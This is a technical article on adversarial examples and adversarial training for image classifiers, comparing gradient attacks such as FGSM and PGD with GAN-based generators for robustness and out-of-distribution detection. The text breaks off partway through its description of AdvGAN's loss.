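# Using generative adversarial networks to produce adversarial examples and to train robust classifiers

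## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and GANs

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, although its correct label is clear to a person. A photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added to its pixels still looks like a panda, yet an image classifier may label it a gibbon. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.

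A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. One, the generator, produces synthetic data, and the other estimates whether a given item is synthetic or real. GANs came from a separate line of research from adversarial examples and were originally designed to imitate a dataset. From about 2017, researchers began using generators to produce adversarial examples.

Most of the experiments use the image collections MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a far larger and more varied set of photographs).

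### Loss, budget and access

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a list of pixel values, and gives a probability for each class. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong that output is when the weights are $\theta$ and the true label is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Ordinary training computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

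Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead compute it with respect to the input, then keep the weights fixed and change the input in the direction that raises the loss.

An attacker may alter an image by any change $\delta$ whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The most common norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel. A typical budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may shift by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also requires the altered pixels to stay within the valid range.

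The perturbation budget is meant to ensure that a person would still give the altered image the same label, but it only does so while it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

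Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker has the target's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither and may have to work through a substitute model. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) describes how the attacker queries the target for labels on a small set of images, trains the substitute on those labels, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In the paper's tests on small greyscale images, such attacks cut accuracy by up to 70%.

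### One gradient step, or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the whole change at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one slope per pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel value with a non-zero slope therefore increases or decreases by $\varepsilon$.

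For example, a linear classifier with two features and invented weights has the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and assigns the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input (0.5, 0.6) belongs to the positive class.

- Before the attack, the score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The probability of the true class is 0.574, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.554.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.574) × (3, −2), or about (−1.28, 0.85). Its signs are (−1, +1).
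- With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.7).
- The score is now 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. The probability of the true class has dropped to 0.450, the loss has risen to 0.798, and the classifier is wrong.

The score fell by 0.5, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (3 + 2). No other change within the budget lowers the score more, so FGSM is exact for a linear model of this kind.

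The effect grows with the number of features. If there are $n$ features and their average absolute weight is $m$, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, although no single feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply, and that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. The attack does work on deep networks, but later evidence weakens the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The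 slope at the original image can therefore poorly predict how the output changes over a step of size $\varepsilon$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and measuring the slope again each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the budget back into the allowed set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven such steps can move a pixel by up to 14, so clipping is needed to keep it within the budget.

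They also checked whether the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

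Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the two alternate for each batch of images. PGD first alters the images with the weights held fixed, then one ordinary training step updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels.

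By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for the outer problem if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The min-max form predates them. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues, traces it to a 2015 paper by Huang and colleagues and describes the PGD version as the standard way to do adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still starts from the same objective and names multi-step PGD as the typical approximation.

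The 2017 results show both the gain and its limits. On CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Against black-box examples computed with PGD on an independently trained copy, it kept 64.2%. An ordinary network scores about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under the same 20-step attack, according to Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Training for Free!*

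Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a large budget, it overfitted to that narrow set and had no resistance to PGD.

Strong attacks, however, require a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. The steps must run in sequence, because each starts from the image the previous one produced. An attack of $K$ steps adds $K$ forward and backward passes to the one pair that updates the weights, so each training step takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as in ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, against 780 minutes for ordinary training.

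The rule slightly overstates the computation required, because the attack needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights, so its backward passes take less computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that an ordinary training step takes about 3 times the computation of one forward pass, while a training step with ten PGD steps takes about 27 times, of which the attack accounts for about 20.

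### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The process begins with a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution $p_z$, usually with far fewer entries than an image has pixels. The generator $G$ turns the code into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks share one objective, which $D$'s training raises and $G$'s training lowers:

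$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by producing images that $D$ classifies as real.

Training alternates between updating the two networks. Early on, the generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, and the second term becomes too flat to give $G$ a useful gradient. The 2014 paper therefore trains $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

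In theory the game has a clean solution. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of generated images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If an image is three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generated one, $D^*$ outputs 0.75. Substituting the formula for $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how different the distributions are, and it is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image.

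Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes explicit that the proof assumes each player can change its whole function freely. In practice, training adjusts the weights of two finite networks and often fails to reach the equilibrium.

### How the two games differ

Adversarial training and GAN training are both min-max problems with a classifier on one side, and both proceed by alternating gradient steps. In a GAN, the discriminator is a classifier with two classes, and the generator produces inputs that raise its loss.

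Adversarial training and GANs differ in what the classifier is trained against. In adversarial training, it is $\delta$, a list of numbers with one entry per pixel. PGD computes $\delta$ separately for each image, which is why the maximum is inside the average in the formula. The perturbation is normally discarded after the classifier's weights are updated, so nothing carries over from one image to the next. A GAN's generator is a network that uses the same weights for all latent codes, and the optimisation over $G$ is outside the average. The generator retains what it learns from one batch for the next, but a shared network may not raise the loss as much as a separate search for each input would.

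The generator in a standard GAN also has no perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. At the ideal equilibrium, the discriminator can do no better than guess. This is the goal of a GAN, but in adversarial training it would mean the classifier had failed. A small $\varepsilon$ prevents that outcome by keeping $x+\delta$ so close to $x$ that the label $y$ remains correct and the classifier can still learn it.

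### Cheaper attacks and more varied ones

Researchers hoped that using a network instead of PGD would make adversarial examples faster to generate and more diverse. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to turn images into adversarial examples, and described the method as "fast to execute" with "exceptional diversity of output".

A trained generator replaces $K$ forward and backward passes with a single forward pass. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the GAN-based attack AdvGAN, proposed the method as a candidate for improving adversarial training because of this speed and its success against defended models. But the generator has to be trained too, and Shafahi and colleagues objected that the approach was still slower than ordinary training and hard to extend to ImageNet, where a GAN would have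 to cover a very wide range of images.

Adversarial training with gradient attacks was also getting faster. Shafahi and colleagues reused the backward pass of each weight update to adjust the perturbation, and trained a CIFAR-10 network in 785 minutes with about the same robust accuracy as seven-step PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM but started it from a random point within the perturbation budget. With a slightly enlarged step, training took 12 minutes and gave 46.1% accuracy under PGD. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and gave 50.7%. The paper calls the two equally effective, despite the gap of more than four points. The gap is wider at larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.2% for FGSM training with a random start and 30.7% for ten-step PGD training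 at $\varepsilon$ = 16/255.

Even so, this changes the baseline for a generator. By Wong and colleagues' count, an epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training, so even a generator that required no computation could at most halve that amount.

FGSM gives one output for a given image and classifier, and repeated runs of PGD differ only through their random starts. A generator that also receives a latent code can, in principle, produce many different attacks on the same image. It is less certain that variety helps within a small budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* concluded that a random start improves FGSM training by shortening the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, and that diversity was not the crucial factor. That finding concerns small changes to existing images. A GAN's generator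 starts from a latent code and needs no existing image, so it can produce inputs outside the budget around every training image, which FGSM and PGD cannot produce from those images.

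## Choosing what to generate: inputs near, within or outside the training distribution

A generator that starts from a latent code can produce inputs that are close to the training images, only resemble them, or are unlike any of them. The choice matters because a classifier learns from labelled inputs, and the correct label is harder to establish for an input far from any labelled image. The table compares four targets, using a traffic-sign classifier as the example.

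| Target | Example | What settles the correct label | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | A photograph of a stop sign in which no colour value shifts by more than 8 out of 255 | Closeness to a labelled photograph | Stop sign |
| On-manifold example | The same sign from another angle and in dimmer light, drawn by a generator that learned from photographs of signs | The class requested from the generator | Stop sign |
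| Unrestricted example | A newly made stop sign with a different font and a smaller size | A person's judgement | Stop sign |
| Out-of-distribution input | A company logo that the classifier takes for a danger sign | Nothing, since none of the classes is correct | Low confidence or rejection |

A generative model's "manifold" is the set of images it can produce. If a GAN's latent code has 100 entries, this set forms a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value. An on-manifold adversarial example lies on that surface.

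These groups overlap. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of the set

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ contains the images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ is the label a person would give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Successful small perturbations and realistic on-manifold examples both meet this condition. In practice, they differ in how an attacker, or someone training a classifier, can know $o(x)$ without asking a person about every image.

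### Who vouches for the label

For a small perturbation, the original image vouches for the label, so adversarial training can reuse the existing labels at no extra cost.

An on-manifold example may be generated without starting from an existing image. Song and colleagues used a GAN whose generator takes a class and a latent code, so each output is labelled with the requested class. That label would always be correct if the generator were ideal.

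They measured how far a real generator falls short of this. For each handwritten digit, they searched over latent codes to make 1,000 images that a defended classifier got wrong. Five paid raters then labelled each image or marked it as not a valid digit, and the majority vote set the final label. On ordinary MNIST images, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. On the generated images, it matched the requested digit 88.8% of the time for one defended classifier and 86.6% for another. For images requested as a 1, the figures were only 57.3% and 48.3%.

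Song and colleagues report these numbers as attack success rates, but the numbers also measure label quality. More than a tenth of the images did not clearly show the requested digit. The search probably makes the problem worse, because it looks for images where the classifier disagrees with the requested label. This can happen because the classifier is wrong or because the generator has drawn the wrong digit. A classifier trained on all these images with their requested labels would learn some of the generator's mistakes.

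Human raters can remove the bad images, but they are slow. At five judgements per image, one training pass over 50,000 new images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would require 250,000 judgements. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces for their tests because raters find them easier to label than CIFAR-10's small photographs.

An out-of-distribution input may belong to none of the classes, leaving even a perfect rater with no correct class to choose. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) add two labels to the list a human rater chooses from, one for natural images that belong to none of the classes and one for noise. They used a GAN to draw logos that traffic-sign detectors mistook for signs. A detector can handle such a logo correctly by reporting no sign, but an ordinary classifier has no such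 option because it must divide a total probability of 1 among its classes. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) report that networks trained on MNIST often give one digit a probability of 91% when the input is random noise.

Training on such inputs therefore needs a different loss. A common choice replaces the label with a uniform target, which asks for equal probability $1/K$ in each of the $K$ classes:

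$$L_{\text{out}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x)$$

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every class receives a probability of 0.1. It rises to 4.15 if one class receives 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. After training, the system rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Another option is to add an explicit "reject" class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tried this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and found that it detected outliers less well than a low-confidence output over the ordinary classes.

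### Why an ordinary GAN stays with its training data

An obvious design for an attack generator adds a term that rewards classifier errors to a term that rewards realism, as AdvGAN does. The following calculation is an illustration of what such a combination can produce, not a published result. Let the generator's output distribution $p_g$ minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[a(x)]$$

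The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_g(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x))$ over generated inputs. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The attack score $a(x)$ is low when the classifier misclassifies $x$, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

Now define a new distribution $q$ by multiplying the data distribution by $e^{-\lambda a(x)}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

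$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, q) - \log Z$$

The generator has no influence on $Z$, so it does best when the divergence is zero, which means

$$p_g(x) = q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\, e^{-\lambda a(x)}}{Z}$$

The attack term changes how often each kind of real input appears. It cannot introduce an input that the data distribution never produces, because it multiplies each input's probability by some factor, and a probability of zero stays zero.

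Suppose that 90% of real inputs belong to a common type that the classifier gets right, with $a = 1$, and 10% to a rare type that it gets wrong, with $a = 0$. Let $\lambda = 2$.

- The common type has weight 0.9 × e⁻² = 0.122.
- The rare type has weight 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.1.
- The rare type's share of the output is 0.1 / (0.122 + 0.1), or about 0.45.

The generator now produces the rare failure 4.5 times as often as it appears in the data, which could be useful for training. With $\lambda = 5$, the share rises to 0.94. A third type that is absent from the data has a share of zero at any $\lambda$, however badly the classifier handles it.

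With an ideal discriminator, the standard GAN objective penalises the generator by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real distributions. This divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even when the two distributions have no inputs in common. Generating only inputs outside the data distribution therefore adds at most 1.39 to the objective, which a strong attack term can outweigh, whereas it makes the KL penalty infinite.

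Suppose the classifier is right on every real input, where $a = 1$, and wrong on some inputs outside the data, where $a = 0$. With $\lambda = 2$, a generator that copies the data has a total of 2. A generator that produces only those misclassified inputs does better, with a total of 1.39.

Even with a capped realism penalty, the standard GAN is not a good source of inputs outside the training distribution. Once the penalty reaches its cap, it is the same for a snow-covered stop sign as for coloured static, so it no longer steers the generator towards images a person would recognise. The cap also depends on the form of the loss. Generators are often trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, and the corresponding penalty grows without limit as the discriminator's output approaches zero.

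One way to generate inputs outside a target model's training distribution is to train the GAN on different data. Kotuliak and colleagues used a GAN trained on logos, so its outputs resembled its own training data but not the data used to train the traffic-sign detectors. Another way is to change the generator's objective so that it rewards outputs unlike the GAN's training data.

### Generators that aim for the gaps

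*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang et al., 2017) changed the objective to train classifiers with few labels. The discriminator has $K+1$ classes, $K$ for real images and one for generated images. It must classify the labelled images correctly, put each unlabelled real image in any of the $K$ real classes, and put generated images in the extra class.

They proved that a perfect generator adds nothing to this arrangement. If generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, the discriminator's best strategy is to assign a probability of 1/2 to the extra class everywhere. It can do this however it divides the inputs among the real classes, so the unlabelled images provide no information about where the class boundaries should go.

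A generator that fills the gaps between classes helps. Dai and colleagues call it a complement generator. Their argument concerns the classifier's feature space, the internal representation from which it computes a linear score for each class. The extra class, for generated images, has a fixed score of 0. After successful training, a real image has at least one class score above 0, and a generated image has none.

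Suppose the network mistook a real cat for a dog, with a dog score of 1, and that a labelled dog has a dog score of 2. Because the scores are linear, every point on the straight line between the two images has a dog score between 1 and 2. But that line crosses the gap between cats and dogs, where the generator has placed its images and the dog score cannot be above 0. This is a contradiction, so the mistake cannot occur. The proof holds only if there is a gap between the classes, each class has at least one labelled image, and the generator covers the whole gap.

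In practice, Dai and colleagues trained the generator with three terms:

- one rewards variety in the outputs;
- one penalises images to which a separate density model, PixelCNN++, assigns a probability above a threshold;
- one keeps the average features of generated images close to those of real images, a technique known as feature matching.

Except for a part that gives no useful gradient, the variety and density terms amount to a KL divergence from a target distribution $p^*$. The target is proportional to $1/p_{\text{data}}(x)$ where real images are common, and constant where they are rare. This KL term pulls the generator towards regions where data are scarce, whereas the one in the earlier calculation pulled it towards the data.

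With 1,000 labels from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the method reduced the error rate from 6.83% with feature matching alone to 4.25%. With 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10, it reduced the error rate from 16.14% to 14.41%.

Most of the gain on SVHN came from making the generated images more varied, rather than from the density penalty, which pushes them away from the data. A variety term alone reduced the error to 4.63%, while adding the density penalty to the otherwise complete method reduced it only from 4.25% to 4.19%. Dai and colleagues attribute the penalty's small effect to the SVHN generator's images already being unrealistic. On MNIST, where the images were realistic, the penalty reduced the number of errors from 85.0 ± 11.7 to 79.5 ± 9.8, but these ranges overlap. They did not test the penalty on CIFAR-10.

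*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) also disputes the theory. It agrees that the generator's distribution should differ from the data, but argues that requiring the generator to fill the entire gap is too demanding. The paper says it is enough for some generated image to have features on a line between those of two real images, at least one of them labelled. An ordinary, imperfect generator is likely to produce such an image by accident.

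### Generators that aim for the edge

Lee and colleagues wanted a classifier that gives low confidence to unfamiliar inputs. Their generator minimises, and its discriminator maximises,

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over classes, $P_\theta(y|x)$ is the classifier's output and $\beta$ is a weight. The KL term is small when the classifier is unsure, so it pushes the generator away from typical training images, which the classifier recognises with confidence. The GAN terms keep the generated images from straying too far from the training data. Together, these terms should lead the generator to produce images at the edge of the training distribution, where real examples become rare.

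The classifier trains at the same time, minimising the usual cross-entropy on real images plus the same KL term on generated ones, which lowers its confidence on the generated images.

Lee and colleagues chose to generate inputs at the edge of the training distribution because the space outside it is too large to sample thoroughly. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When they trained the classifier with 100 outliers from the whole square, it remained overconfident near the data. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a central square 40 units wide, it was confident only near the data.

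In adversarial training, the attacker raises a loss that the classifier lowers, but here the generator and the classifier both lower the KL term. Training therefore pushes the generator toward inputs about which the classifier is already unsure. It does not directly push the generator toward out-of-distribution inputs that the classifier labels with confidence, which are the dangerous failures. The title of *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) names these inputs as its target.

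The joint training still improved detection. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar test images, then measured how many images it rejected from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The rejection rate rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which still accepted most of the scenes, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for an SVHN classifier.

They also tried real outliers, with mixed results. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers rejected essentially all unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN images as outliers rejected 99.8% of SVHN test images but only 10.5% of LSUN images, fewer than when it was trained without outliers. It had only learned to recognise the house numbers in SVHN. The GAN did better than this one narrow collection, but that doesn't show that generated outliers are better than real ones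 in general.

The GAN figures also benefited from tuning for known outliers. For each outlier collection, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the learning rate, batch size and $\beta$, which a practitioner cannot do without knowing which outliers will arrive.

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) later questioned whether the generator finds the edge of the data by itself. In an earlier two-dimensional demonstration, the generated samples surrounded the data, but the classifier had already trained on nearby outliers, so the GAN could simply follow what the classifier had already learned. When the 2019 paper repeated the joint training on two-dimensional data, the generated points lay close to the data but left parts of the edge uncovered, even after much tuning. The loss rewards each generated point for lying where the classifier is unsure,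 but it does not require the points to cover the whole edge.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same failure and proposes moving each training example off the manifold directly instead of using a GAN. Each example then contributes its own outliers, so coverage no longer depends on how varied a shared generator's samples are.

### Real images as outliers

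Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform target and replaced the generator with a large collection of real images. They call the method outlier exposure. It fine-tunes a classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}[L_{\text{out}}(x)]$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images. This is Lee and colleagues' classifier loss up to a constant, so the main change is the source of the outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures gathered from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from it and tested on other outlier collections that had played no part in training.

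They then compared the two sources using Lee and colleagues' public code. In the table, "false alarms" is the share of familiar images that the system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. "Ranking" (the AUROC) is the probability that an outlier gets a higher outlier score than a familiar image, and random scoring would give 50%.

| Classifier | Measure | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
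|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms (lower is better) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ranking (higher is better) | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms (lower is better) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ranking (higher is better) | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN outliers improved the ranking slightly and made false alarms more frequent on CIFAR-10. Real outliers improved every figure substantially.

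The last column describes a network that trained first with the GAN and then with real outliers, so the table does not compare the two sources separately. Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses this by testing outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier that never trained with a GAN. False alarms fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, so the GAN was evidently unnecessary for the improvement.

The comparison may have put the GAN at a disadvantage in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and did not tune them for each outlier collection. This matches the situation of a practitioner facing unknown outliers, but it may understate what the method can do. The generator was also a DCGAN, a 2015 design that could not reliably generate larger images, so they left those images out. The result does not show how a stronger generator would perform.

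Variety again appears to matter. When Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier from CIFAR-100, the average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, rose from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with 30, and further classes added almost nothing. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the full supply. Adding random noise to training images did not help, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect other outliers.

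They also found a drawback to using outliers near the edge of the training distribution. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but slightly reduced detection of simple ones such as noise. For text, however, making the outliers more similar to the training data helped considerably, because the network could otherwise tell the two apart by superficial cues.

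Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and found that it generally assigned higher probability to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Used as an outlier detector, it had a ranking score of 15.8%, far below chance. Dai and colleagues used the same type of model for their density penalty. A generator that avoids only inputs that such a model rates as probable could therefore miss a whole region of obvious outliers.

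### Using the discriminator as the detector

A GAN's discriminator is trained to recognise real data, but theory gives little reason to expect it to detect outliers without further training. The formula for the ideal discriminator is undefined where the real and generated distributions are both zero, and many outliers lie in such regions. GAN training does not determine the discriminator's output there.

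Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, 2025) tested the idea on a motorised ankle support. The device should assist walking and jogging and switch itself off during unfamiliar movements, because a push at the wrong moment can trip the wearer. They trained several detectors on sensor data from nine people walking and jogging, then tested them on three new people who also sat, lay down, climbed stairs and exercised.

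Each detector's score was the share of unfamiliar movements it caught plus the share of familiar ones it accepted, minus 100%. The discriminator scored 63.0% and classed jogging as unfamiliar, although jogging was in its training data. An ensemble of seven networks scored 92.3%. It flags a movement when the networks' predictions of the wearer's position in the stride differ.

The ensemble had the advantage of stride labels, which the GAN did not need. Among the methods without these labels, another ensemble scored 70.9% and an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, scored 58.5%. The GAN therefore did not score lowest, but Tourk and colleagues found it the hardest to tune and chose the stride ensemble for their outdoor trial.

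### Natural shifts that keep their label

Some out-of-distribution inputs have a correct label. A stop sign covered in snow may look unlike anything in a training set collected in summer, but it is still a stop sign. Rejecting such an input is a cautious fallback, but classifying it correctly is better. Training on small perturbations does not prepare a classifier for this case, because snow changes many pixels by much more than $\varepsilon$.

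Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained classifiers for such changes with what they call a model of natural variation. This is a function $G(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns the same scene under different conditions, where $\delta$ controls the change. Some changes, such as rotation, have a known formula. For weather there is none, so they learned the function from unlabelled images using MUNIT, a GAN-based method for translating images from one style to another. The training problem then becomes

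$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, G(x,\delta), y)\Big]$$

This has the same structure as ordinary adversarial training, but $\delta$ now selects a form of snowfall or lighting instead of listing pixel changes. The original image's label still applies, provided that the translation preserves the object. If the model changed a speed limit sign from 30 to 80 while adding snow, the classifier would learn from a wrong label.

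Robey and colleagues tested the approach on twelve datasets. In the best case, their classifiers were 30 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives on parts of ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added snow, fog, blur and similar corruptions. They also combined models of variation to handle two changes at once, and found that a model learned on one dataset could help a classifier on another. Better models of variation gave more robust classifiers, so the quality of the generator limits the classifier's robustness.

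This success is consistent with the reweighting calculation. The generator can add snow because its training data included snowy images, which are outside the classifier's labelled training data. The approach therefore suits a change that someone has anticipated and can photograph, even without labels, but it offers no general way to discover changes that no one has anticipated.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, later applied a related method to cases in which images from the test conditions are unavailable. MUNIT learns to translate images between several training sources, and the classifier then learns to give consistent results across those translations. The translations can only represent kinds of variation that already appear among the training sources.

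## Training a generator to attack a fixed classifier

The simplest way to build an attack generator is to train it to fool a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Xiao, Li and colleagues took this approach with AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. AdvGAN's generator takes a real image instead of a latent code and returns a perturbation small enough that the image's existing label still applies.

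### How AdvGAN works

Each training step has five parts:

1. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, with one number for each pixel value.
2. Adding the two gives the attacked image $x + G(x)$.
3. The discriminator $D$ receives attacked and unaltered images and estimates which are which.
4. The target classifier $f$ classifies the attacked image.
5. The discriminator's weights change to separate the two kinds of image better. The generator's weights change to lower its total loss, using gradients that pass back through both $D$ and $f$.

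The total loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the classifier is from choosing the attacker's target class $t$. Xiao and colleagues take the highest score among the other classes, subtract the score of $t$, and replace any negative result with zero. If a classifier gives a stop sign a score of 4 for "stop" and 1 for the target "speed limit", the loss is 3. Once "speed limit" has the highest score, the loss is zero, and making the classifier more confident in the mistake doesn't lower it further.

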